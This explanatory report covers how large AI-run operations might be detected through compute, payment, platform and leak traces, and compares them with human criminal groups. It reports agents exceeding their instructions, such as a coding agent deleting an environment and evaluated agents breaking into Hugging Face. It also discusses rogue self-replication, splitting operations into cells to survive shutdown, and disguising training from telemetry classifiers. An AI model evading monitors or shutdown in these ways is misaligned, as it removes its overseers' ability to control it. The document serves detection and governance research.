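# Telemetry and Footprint Detection of Large AI-Run Operations

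## What an AI-run operation is and who can see it

An AI-run operation is a sustained activity in which AI agents do most of the work, with or without people directing them. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a given goal in many steps, such as browsing websites, running code, sending messages and paying for services. The operation may be lawful, such as a company's customer service, or criminal, such as a fraud ring or a hacking campaign.

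Like any organisation, an AI-run operation leaves records with outside parties as it grows, because they log its use of computing power, transfers of money, new accounts and traffic. Telemetry is the part of these records that service providers collect automatically about the use of their systems. The footprint is everything the operation leaves with outside parties, including telemetry. An observer is any party that holds part of the footprint.

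It is an open question whether this footprint makes a large AI-run operation easier to detect than a human group doing the same amount of work. Splitting an operation among many units (accounts, servers or self-contained groups of agents) so that each looks small might defeat detection or only slow it.

### Who is in charge

The agents in an AI-run operation may follow people's directions, go beyond what their operator asked, or run with no operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) draws part of this distinction by separating cases where people deliberately release self-replicating agents from cases where agents replicate on their own initiative.

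In a directed operation, someone sets the goal, pays the bills and collects the proceeds. That person's bank account, device and any accomplices add to the operation's footprint. An investigator who finds the person can often stop the agents too.

Agents that exceed their instructions usually start inside a legitimate organisation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds real incidents as simulations. In one, a coding agent called Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and in another, agents under evaluation reached three outside organisations. In such cases the operator normally has the fullest records and can switch the agents off. Outsiders see accounts in a real company's name and bills paid on time, so they have little reason to look closely until something breaks.

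The case with no operator is the most speculative. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "rogue replication": agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and the resulting population keeps running after the task it was deployed for has ended. Investigators could still trace its actions to the organisation that first launched it, although nobody there now oversees it. An operation can therefore move from one case to another, starting as an ordinary deployment and ending with no one in charge. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites frontier agents' attempts to copy themselves in controlled evaluations as evidence that the possibility deserves attention, though these attempts do not show that a population could survive in the wild.

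### The observers

The footprint is spread across parties that mostly do not share their records. The table lists the main parties. Inference, in the first row, means running a trained model to produce output.

| Observer | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, amount of inference, account and payment details | What the agents do elsewhere; everything, if the operation runs a downloadable model on other machines |
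| Cloud provider | Machines rented, hours of use, payments, volume of traffic | The purpose of the work |
| Bank, payment firm or currency exchange | Payers, payees, amounts, dates | What the recipient did with the service or goods bought |
| Platform or website | Sign-ups, posts, connection and browser traces | The same operation's accounts on other sites |
| Network operator | Addresses, timing and volume of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic |
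| Owner of a device | Programs, files and connections on that device | Activity on anyone else's machines |
| Victim | Logs of the fraud or intrusion at its own end | Other victims, and usually the operator |

How much an observer sees also depends on the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector that looks for unsanctioned agents on company computers. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left evidence in all six layers that the detector examines: its running process, a connection to its provider's dedicated address range, the command shells it ran, its installed software, its configuration folders and the changing date on its project history. A short home-made script with the same behaviour left evidence in only two layers, through a connection and a shell. Even a connection can be poor evidence, because eight of the 184 entries in the detector's catalogue of network services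 that agents contact are for services that also handle traffic unrelated to AI. The detector never gives a connection to one of those eight even medium confidence without other evidence.

A website sees a different part of the operation. For *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers sent web agents to a test site and recorded each visit at three layers: the TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection; the HTTP requests, which fetch the pages; and the agent's behaviour in the browser. They gave the three open-source agents the same underlying model so that any differences among them would come from the agent software. A match at these layers can suggest which product is visiting, but not which customer sent it.

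Each observer sees only a small part of an operation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public sources might reveal a loss of control over AI, therefore hypothesises that observers must watch several layers at once: what a system outputs, what it spends on infrastructure and where it is deployed. Its chapter on infrastructure draws on a literature review and four expert interviews, so the proposal is a reasoned guess rather than a trial result. It also faces the problem shown in the table, because different companies often hold the three kinds of record.

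Investigators who have the records may still be unable to understand them without help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did most of the transcript analysis. The investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts from agents that had run for days, which is far better access than any bank or website would have. He reported that they could not have understood the transcripts, especially in aggregate, without relying heavily on AI tools, and that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the agents under investigation.

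### The dispute over labour and detectability

The argument about whether size reveals an AI-run operation took shape in a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The discussion began with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). Autonomous replication and adaptation means that an AI system copies itself to new machines, covers its own expenses and adjusts to obstacles. Segerie thought that once such a system could adapt well enough to avoid detection and shutdown, removing it would probably be impossible. He expected early versions to be "very dumb" and thought it might be possible to stop them.

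Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed. He argued that a self-replicating system would have to live at the fringes of society while people tried to find it, and that once it spent large sums it would also have to fool ordinary law enforcement. He limited this claim to models of roughly human or slightly greater ability, excluding superintelligent systems. Greenblatt replied that these agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation had ever had. Ngo answered, "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are", and the easier to shut down. He conceded that it would be hard to stop the crimes that might fund such agents, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop the agents from paying for computing power. Greenblatt doubted that stopping these payments would be easy, because lawful purchases and rentals of the necessary machines seemed difficult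 to restrict.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, then argued that such an operation could survive. Assuming the agents had money, they would still need to get processors, set them up, and evade those who wanted to shut the agents down. He thought processors were too widespread and identity checks too light for anyone to deny the agents all access. To evade shutdown, he proposed that an operation might run as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with enough labour to work out its security independently. He thought it "quite plausible" that the authorities would then fail to shut them all down, as they have often failed to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks despite great effort.

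Wijk hedged this heavily, defending only the view that AIs of about human level "might be difficult to fully shut down" in a world like that of 2024. He did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% or more of the world's processors, or enough to rival a well-funded lawful company. He believed the world could shut them out of most of the supply and certainly limit their scale. He also did not claim that these skills alone would let them take over or do significant damage, or that fairly dumb agents replicating their way to disaster should be a main worry. He had also written that an AI without the necessary security skills could not pose a threat. When Greenblatt objected that such an AI could still do harm from inside the company that built it, Wijk agreed that he had claimed too much and limited the point to rogue agents operating independently.

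Ngo was talking about size and Wijk about persistence, so their positions are closer than they look. An operation could be too conspicuous to grow large and still too scattered to eradicate. Neither offered data on detection. Whether hundreds of cells can keep their security independent of one another is still disputed, and depends on how evidence adds up across cells and how hard it is to keep them separate.

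### From detection to shutdown

Part of the confusion comes from the word "caught", which covers four separate achievements:

- Detection: an observer concludes that some AI-run operation is present.
- Identification: observers work out which accounts, servers or groups of agents belong to it. This requires linking, the inference that two or more units are parts of the same operation.
- Attribution: investigators establish who, if anyone, runs it.
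- Shutdown: someone with the power to do so stops enough of the units that the operation does not recover.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A bank may notice a suspicious payment pattern without learning which servers the money rented. A website may recognise the make of an agent, as in the experiment above, without learning who sent it. Attribution may be enough to stop agents that exceeded their instructions, because the operator can turn them off. It may help very little when the agents have no operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that once a self-sustaining population has spread across open networks, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

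Shutdown is also where splitting an operation into cells has its most obvious effect. Suppose an operation has 200 cells and observers find and close 95% of them. Detection has worked well, but ten cells remain, and the operation may grow back if each can copy itself. Ngo's remark mentions detection and shutdown together, whereas Wijk's argument depends only on shutdown failing.

### The fair comparison

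A large AI-run operation can be easier to detect than a small one without being easier to detect than a human group. Large human groups also attract notice, because they have to recruit, pay and trust their members, and any member may talk. The useful comparison is with a human group that produces the same output, and headcount is a poor measure of output.

A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time person. Using it as the unit lets human and AI-run operations be compared at the same amount of work. If a fraud group of 50 people answers 5,000 messages a day and one running copy of an agent can answer 500, then ten copies match the group, and a worker-equivalent is a fifth of a copy. Comparing 50 people with 50 copies would make the AI side look conspicuous merely because it was answering five times as many messages. If agents make many mistakes and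 need other agents to check them, comparing equal numbers of people and copies can instead make the AI side look less conspicuous than it would be if it did the same work as the people.

Some of the footprint is the same whether people or AIs do the work. The 5,000 messages have to be sent from accounts on some platform, and the victims' money has to arrive somewhere. But an AI workforce requires inference and rented machines, while a human one requires wages and involves people who know enough to expose the operation. Which is easier to detect therefore depends on whether the records that only an AI workforce creates are more revealing than those that only a human workforce would create.

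### Base rates and false alarms

A trace that nearly every illicit operation leaves may still be a poor way to find one, because honest users leave it too. How useful the trace is depends on the base rate, which is the share of all observed units that belong to an illicit operation.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are illicit, a base rate of 0.1%. Its test catches 99% of illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The test catches 990 of the 1,000 illicit accounts and misses ten. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Out of 10,980 alarms, 990 are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*:

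share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The false-alarm rate matters most here. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and makes about half of all alarms correct, while raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add only ten true alarms. When illicit accounts are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct. With 100 illicit accounts in the million instead of 1,000, the original test gives 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

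Evidence that an account is AI-run does little to raise the probability that it is unlawful, because lawful agents are common. DataDome, which sells protection against unwanted bots, counted nearly 8 billion requests from AI agents on its network in the first two months of 2026 (*agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far*, 2026). It also found that 80% of agents do not properly identify themselves to the websites they visit, so even a missing or doubtful label is normal. One agent may make thousands of requests, but if most of the requests were lawful, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the lawful ones would have produced tens of millions of false alarms in those two months.

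False alarms limit both what an observer can know and what it can do. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 10,980 alarms in the example would take one person 1,830 hours, about a year's work. If the provider instead suspends every flagged account without review, it suspends about ten honest accounts for each illicit one. Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged accounts would leave about 980 true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. They may not be, because an honest business unusual enough to trigger one test may well trigger the other.

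## What exposes a human group as it grows

False alarms matter much less when someone inside an operation talks. A member of a fraud ring who goes to the police can name the others, so investigators don't have to pick them out of a million accounts. As a human group grows, it adds people who could inform on it and who need wages, instructions and somewhere to work. Replacing them with AI agents removes many of these risks of exposure but creates others.

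### Why illegal firms stay small

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter studied bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game, an illegal lottery. He used police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and criminal informants. He found small businesses, many of them short-lived, rather than the control through violence and political connections that many people attributed to the Mafia. *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), his National Institute of Justice essay on what changes when a product becomes illegal, explains why such businesses should be common.

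An illegal business cannot enforce its contracts. Its owner cannot sue if an employee steals the takings or a supplier fails to deliver. The business also has no audited accounts to show a lender, and it cannot advertise. Lawful firms rely on enforceable contracts, audited accounts and advertising to grow.

Every employee also becomes a possible informant. Employees know more than anyone else about the owner's crimes, including planned deals. Reuter assumes that police rank the people in an illegal market by importance and will generally let a minor figure stay free in return for useful information about a bigger one. An arrested employee can therefore offer information about the owner in exchange for freedom, but the owner could not go free by informing on an employee.

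Owners can protect themselves, but each method costs money or limits growth. In one of Reuter's examples, a heroin wholesaler uses agents to recruit the people who dilute the drug, so that they may never learn his real name. High wages give employees a reason to keep the owner out of prison, but raise his costs. Threats require a reputation for violence, and employees will want extra pay for the risk of being punished by mistake. Relatives may be more loyal, but their number is limited.

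Employees also worry that a colleague's arrest will expose them. In a group of 100 people who all know each other, one arrest threatens the other 99, but it threatens only nine if the owner divides the group into ten separate crews of ten. Small crews lose the savings of large-scale work and take more managing, a trade-off also studied in research on the structure of covert networks.

Reuter expects an illegal firm to be smaller than a lawful firm in the same trade, but he derives no upper limit on its size. He also accepts that single groups have controlled some illegal markets, especially where one police force had sole authority. Paoli, in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, argues that illegal markets do not inherently tend to produce large enterprises. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, call criminal organisations "life-size" but note that they do control markets in some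 times and places.

### Size and the risk of arrest

If every extra member is a possible informant, dealers in large drug organisations might be expected to last less time than dealers in small ones. Bouchard and Ouellet (2011), in *Is small beautiful?*, tested this on 112 men in prison who had dealt drugs in the three years before their incarceration. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to analyse how long something lasts before it fails. With a single explanatory factor, it has the form

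h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here *h(t)* is the rate of arrest at time *t* among dealers who are still free, and *h₀(t)* is that rate when *x* is zero. *x* is a characteristic such as the size of the dealer's organisation, and *β* measures how strongly *x* raises or lowers the rate, with zero meaning no effect.

Bouchard and Ouellet found no relation between the size of a drug-dealing organisation and how long dealers lasted before arrest. Dealers with larger core criminal networks, meaning their closest criminal contacts, lasted longer. The cocaine trade was riskier than the cannabis trade, and dealers who used hard drugs were arrested sooner.

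All 112 men in the study had ended up in prison, so it compares dealers the police caught early with dealers they caught late, and leaves out those they never caught. A sample of this size could also miss a modest effect. And the study followed individual dealers, whereas an organisation can survive the arrest of one dealer.

Even so, the findings are evidence against a simple rule that each additional member shortens everyone's career. They may still be compatible with Reuter's argument, because owners of larger organisations may already be paying for smaller crews and higher wages. In that case, larger size would mean higher costs instead of more arrests. The result for networks suggests that people can protect an operation as well as expose it. If so, replacing them with agents would lose some of that protection.

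### A model of leaks from inside

David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly a secret fails as more people share it. He wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, but the formula applies to any group whose members could reveal it:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

- *L* is the probability that at least one leak has exposed the group by time *t*.
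- *N* is the number of people who know the secret, which the formula holds constant.
- *t* is the time in years.
- *p* is the chance that any one person exposes the group in a year, deliberately or by accident.
- exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718.

Ross sets out the derivation in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If people act independently, all *N* of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this probability as the average rate of leaks in a Poisson process, the usual model for rare, independent events. The probability of no leak in *t* years is then exp(−*t* × rate), and subtracting that from 1 gives *L*.

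Grimes's preferred value of *p* is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about one leak a year for every 245,000 people. For 10,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.040. Over ten years that adds up to 0.40, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−0.40), or about 33%. For 100 people, the yearly rate is only 0.00041.

| People who know | Exposed within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Time until exposure is 95% likely |
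|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | About 7,300 years |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 33% | 98% | About 75 years |

Ross uses the 100-person case to argue that the model cannot rule out small conspiracies. At the same value of *p*, a conspiracy could include at most about 2,500 people for five years, or about 1,250 for ten, and keep its chance of exposure to 5%.

Grimes's original calculation was wrong for groups whose size changes. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out the error three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a leak had already happened falling over time, which is impossible. His *Correction*, published that March, adds up the changing rate over the whole period. The error doesn't affect his main conclusions or the formula above, which assumes a constant *N*.

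### How reliable is the leak rate?

The value of *p* is much less well supported than the algebra. Grimes estimated it from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that each scandal's chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it became public, and solved the formula for *p*.

| Scandal | People | Years | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
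| Tuskegee, a US study that withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The FBI estimate is about 60 times the PRISM estimate. With the FBI figure, a 100-person group has about a 21% chance of exposure within ten years, compared with 0.4% in the previous table. In the discussion that nmrqip began, Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general value from so few cases that differed so much. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had deliberately used the lowest.

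That choice favours the conspirators, and so does the way Grimes counted them. He used the whole staff of the NSA for PRISM, although he thought that far fewer employees knew about it. If only 3,000 had known, the same calculation would make *p* ten times as high. But Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could sample only conspiracies that came to light, which may make his estimate too high. Grimes acknowledges this bias and judges that his cautious assumptions outweigh it, but its size is unknown because nobody can count the conspiracies still hidden.

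Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had taken no part in the misconduct he revealed at the FBI laboratory. Hagen grants that all three were insiders, so their cases are still some evidence about leaks from within. But the relevant *N* would then be the number of people in a position to find out, and an institution's total staff is a poor measure of that.

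Grimes also assumes that any leak ends a conspiracy, but Hagen points out that people may disbelieve a confession and that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A criminal group, for example, may finish its work before anyone talks. For hacking groups, a closer human comparison may be how long intruders stay in a network before someone notices them.

The unit of time also distorts the results for very large groups. When the formula uses the yearly chance of at least one leak as its rate, no group can reach a 95% risk of exposure in less than about three years, because that chance cannot exceed 1. In 2016 Grimes calculated 3.17 years for 714,000 drug-company employees hiding a cure for cancer. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) converted essentially the same *p* to a weekly rate and calculated that exposure would become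 95% likely after 45 weeks for 886,640 drug-company employees hiding a COVID-19 hoax. The larger workforce explains little of the difference, because the yearly formula would still give about 3.1 years. For 10,000 people at the lowest *p*, the choice of unit changes the result by only about 2%.

The formula is therefore useful for comparing groups of different sizes under stated assumptions, but it does not reliably predict when a particular group will fail.

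### What changes when the workers are agents

Ngo argued that rogue agents become easier to detect as they gain more labour. With human labour, one reason is that each employee is a possible informant, as Reuter noted. AI agents have no prison sentence that they could shorten by informing, so Ngo's claim about them has to rest mainly on other kinds of exposure.

| Exposure in a human group | Counterpart in an AI-run operation |
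|---|---|
| Wages for every worker | No wages, but payments or other arrangements for inference and machines |
| Recruitment, in which someone may refuse and tell the police | No recruitment of workers, but new accounts and rentals that providers may check |
| Travel, meetings and premises | No travel by agents, but connections to the machines on which they run |
| Quarrels over pay, blame or status | No grievances over pay, but errors and conflicting actions that outsiders may notice |
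| Arrested members who talk | No plea bargain, but stored instructions and logs that investigators may seize |
| Workers who leak from conscience or by accident | Instances that refuse, disclose the activity or report it |
| Instructions that crews can pass on by word of mouth | Prompts and outputs, which a model provider may log |
| Workers who can lie low and still know the plan | A constant need for computing power while the agents work |

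Logs can reduce the secrecy gained by dividing a workforce. Reuter's wholesaler can keep one crew from knowing about another. An operator can likewise give each agent only part of the plan, but if all the agents work through one account, the model provider may still hold all their prompts and outputs. With a downloadable model, the developer has no such central record, though the owner of the machines running it still has records of their use.

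An instance may also reveal the activity without any of the motives that lead people to inform. It might include part of its instructions in a message to a victim, answer a stranger's question too fully, or send a report to someone outside the operation. The scandals Grimes studied provide no estimate of how often this would happen.

His assumption of independence also fits copies of a model badly. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 0.1% chance of disclosing the activity in a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they are copies that always behave alike, the chance is only 0.1%, but then all 1,000 disclose it. Actual copies would fall between these extremes because they handle different material and can give different outputs even from the same material.

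### The people who remain

An operation with a human director still has someone who can confess, quarrel with a partner or make a mistake. It may also need people to open bank accounts, pass identity checks, collect money or goods, and do physical work. Each of them may know enough to inform on the director, and each is likely to know more when there are fewer of them. Victims and suppliers can also report what they have seen.

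When agents exceed their instructions inside a lawful organisation, many more people may be able to notice. Like Whitehurst at the FBI, employees who had no part in the activity have little reason to protect it. Once agents run without an operator, there may be no accomplice to arrest.

If an AI-run operation does the work of 10,000 people but only ten people know about it, the chance that one of them exposes it within ten years is about 0.04% at Grimes's lowest *p*, compared with 33% for an all-human group of 10,000. If each of the ten were a hundred times as likely to leak, because they knew more or faced more pressure, the chance would still be about 4%.

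Traces that only an AI workforce leaves could cancel this advantage if they exposed the operation about as often as informants expose a human group. These traces include provider records, payments and instances that disclose the activity. Multiplying *N* by *p*, which avoids the yearly ceiling, gives the 10,000-person group about one expected leak every 24 years at the PRISM value and about two and a half a year at the FBI value. The two rates differ by a factor of 60, so the leak model cannot settle which kind of operation is easier to detect. That depends on how often the AI-specific traces lead someone to the operation.

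## The compute an AI workforce uses and who records it

AI agents need computing power to work, so compute is the most obvious trace that distinguishes an AI workforce from a human one. Compute exposes an operation only if the amount is unusual or if someone who records it can tell what the machines are doing.

### From workers to chips

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Estimating how much hardware an AI workforce needs therefore starts with how many tokens an agent writes to do one person's daily work.

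Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The second uses the tokens GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. That was 100,000 to 1 million, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work. The second method suits this comparison better because it starts from finished work, but it covers only software tasks that AI can already do. Epoch's combined estimate was that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

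The example below assumes 2.6 million tokens a day, which is what an agent produces if it writes 30 tokens a second around the clock. One continuously running agent is then one worker-equivalent. For *N* worker-equivalents:

- chips = *N* × tokens per second per worker / tokens per second per chip
- power = chips × power per chip
- monthly rent = chips × hourly price × 730 hours

NVIDIA reports that each chip in its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that works as one large server, can support 57.5 agents at once running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download. At 30 tokens a second per agent, that is 1,725 tokens a second per chip, or about 124,000 per rack. The benchmark behind the 57.5 figure replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the service becomes too slow, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026).

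A separate calculation gives almost the same throughput. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a different open model, Kimi K2.6, and checks its calculation against published hardware tests. For requests with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, its worldwide estimate works out to about 125,000 output tokens per second per rack. The match is partly luck, since the models and chips differ.

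NVIDIA puts power use at 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts per agent. Artificial Analysis measured only the chips and their memory, so the example doubles the wattage to allow for other equipment and cooling. The example uses a rental price of $9.50 an hour. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, set this price for NVIDIA's similar B300 chip from October 2026.

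An AI workforce of 1,000 worker-equivalents needs 30,000 tokens a second. At 1,725 tokens a second per chip, that takes 17.4 chips, which draw about 33 kilowatts and cost about $121,000 a month.

| Worker-equivalents | Tokens per second | Chips | Racks | Power | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.33 kW | $1,200 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 17 | 0.24 | 33 kW | $121,000 |
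| 100,000 | 3 million | 1,740 | 24 | 3.3 MW | $12.1 million |

The smallest operation cannot rent a sixth of a chip and run this model on it, because a model this large needs several chips to hold it. The operation would have to rent more capacity than it uses or buy tokens from a provider that shares machines among customers.

### How far the answer moves

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows on request length use Epoch's estimates for Kimi K2.6, and all but the last use Nebius's on-demand prices.

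| Assumption | Chips for 10 | Chips for 1,000 | Chips for 100,000 | Monthly rent for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.17 | 17 | 1,740 | $121,000 |
| 240,000 tokens per worker per day | 0.02 | 1.6 | 160 | $11,000 |
| 8 million tokens per worker per day | 0.54 | 54 | 5,400 | $370,000 |
| Requests with 8,000 tokens of input | 0.05 | 5 | 520 | $36,000 |
| Requests with 128,000 tokens of input | 2.1 | 210 | 21,000 | $1.4 million |
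| Older H200 chips | 7.1 | 710 | 71,000 | $2.8 million |
| All work done in eight hours a day, chips kept all day | 0.52 | 52 | 5,200 | $360,000 |
| Owner's cost instead of rental price | 0.17 | 17 | 1,740 | $29,000 |

The age of the chips makes the largest difference. An H200, from NVIDIA's previous generation, supported only 1.4 agents in the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis cautions that the real gap may be smaller, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 itself. The speed threshold is also uncertain. NVIDIA puts the slowest level of service at 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis put it at 20 at launch. If the GB300 result applies only at 20 tokens a second, the example needs 50% more chips.

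Long requests are expensive because the model has to keep earlier text in memory as it writes. An agent that works on one problem for days would be closer to the 128,000-token row than one that answers short messages. The cost also depends on the model. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, a million tokens on B300 chips cost the owner $0.004 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $0.103 with Kimi K3, a larger model.

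An operation that can tolerate slow agents may save a lot of money. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* put the GB300's cost at about $0.01 per million tokens when each user received 72 tokens a second, and $0.10 at 109. SemiAnalysis warns that some of its setups count only part of the hardware, so the tenfold difference is a rough guide. The last row of the table uses the same page's figure for the owner's cost, $2.31 per GB300 chip-hour.

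The range widens further when these assumptions are combined. A thousand worker-equivalents that each write 240,000 tokens a day and handle short requests need about half a chip's capacity. If each writes 8 million tokens a day on H200s, they need about 2,200 chips. An observer therefore cannot infer the size of a workforce from its chip count without knowing the model and the kind of work.

### How much the legitimate market hides

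Epoch estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could together write 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000-token inputs. The example's 100,000 worker-equivalents would use 0.05% of that capacity, 1,000 would use 0.0005%, and ten would use 0.000005%. If each worker-equivalent wrote 8 million tokens a day with 128,000-token inputs, 100,000 of them would use almost 2%, partly because the longer inputs would cut total capacity to 500 million tokens a second. These chips made up only about 40% of the computing power Epoch counted, and Epoch expects inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

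A single provider compares an operation's usage with that of its other customers, not with worldwide usage. Epoch cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. On that basis, ten worker-equivalents would use about as much as 26 Meta employees. An operation of 1,000 would use about 3% as much as Meta and look like a medium-sized business. An operation of 100,000 would use about three times as much as Meta and could hardly pass as an ordinary account.

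Some lawful users consume far more than that average. Epoch also cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 and the accompanying input. About 520 engineers spending the full $300 would match the example's 1,000 worker-equivalents. A provider that flagged every account of this size would mostly flag software companies.

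### Who records what

Who holds the records of an operation's compute use depends on how it gets the compute. It can buy tokens through a model provider's interface, rent servers, own its hardware or use someone else's machines without permission.

| Source of compute | Billing | Utilisation and power | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's interface | Provider has the account, payer and number of tokens | Provider measures machines shared by many customers | Provider may log them |
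| Rented servers | Cloud provider has the payer, machines and hours | Cloud provider can measure each machine | On the rented machine, under the customer's control |
| Owned hardware | Sellers, landlord and electricity company have invoices | Owner controls the chips' own readings; electricity company meters the building | Only the operator has them |
| Stolen machines | Victim gets the bill | Victim or its cloud provider can measure the extra load | May remain on the victim's machines |

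An operation reveals the most about itself when it uses a model provider's interface, because one company can compare what the account spends with what its agents are asked to do. The interface is also more expensive. At the Claude prices behind Epoch's Apple calculation, 1,000 worker-equivalents would cost about $4.7 million a month, compared with $121,000 for rented chips running an open model at full load. The models differ in ability, but a large operation has a financial reason to move to rented servers, where the records contain less information about its purpose.

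Cloud providers can measure how hard a machine is working without reading the customer's files. But high utilisation is weak evidence, because customers who rent expensive chips intend to use them. An ordinary web server whose processor suddenly runs at full load all night is more suspicious than a rack of AI chips doing the same.

When an operator owns its hardware, the chips' readings are only as trustworthy as the operator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that present chips offer little trusted telemetry and that a well-resourced owner can modify them. It explores timing and memory measurements that might still reveal heavy use, though heavy use is not necessarily illicit. An outside power meter removes the need to trust the chips, but the example's 1,000 worker-equivalents draw only 33 kilowatts, no more than many small businesses. A workforce of 100,000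 in one place would need as much electricity as a small data centre.

An operation that runs on stolen machines makes no payment for them, but their owner has a reason to investigate an unexplained bill or a slow server.

### Telling one workload from another

Researchers have tested whether these measurements reveal what kind of computation a chip is running. Most want to detect training, the process that creates or changes a model, because many proposals for AI regulation apply to large training runs. An AI workforce, however, mainly uses inference.

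Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected data from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models. Once a second, they read nine built-in counters, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training from inference and other work.

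The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. But training runs made up 62% of the collection. If they were 1% of the jobs in a real data centre, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work, using 20 families of methods. To imitate an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family out of the classifier's training data and tested on it. Average accuracy on methods designed without access to the classifier was 95.2%. However, detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families, and accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43% to 87%. Classifiers trained on data from consumer cards often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so the headline accuracy depends on having examples from suitable hardware.

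Measurements from outside the chip can also show what kind of work it is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a current probe on a single H200 took 10 million readings a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, researchers distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to the classifier. Few outside observers could place a probe that close to someone else's chip.

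A meter on a building's electricity supply is more practical but receives a blurred signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which chips compute together, exchange results and start again about once a second. The method follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulated power readings, it caught at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator made no attempt to hide.

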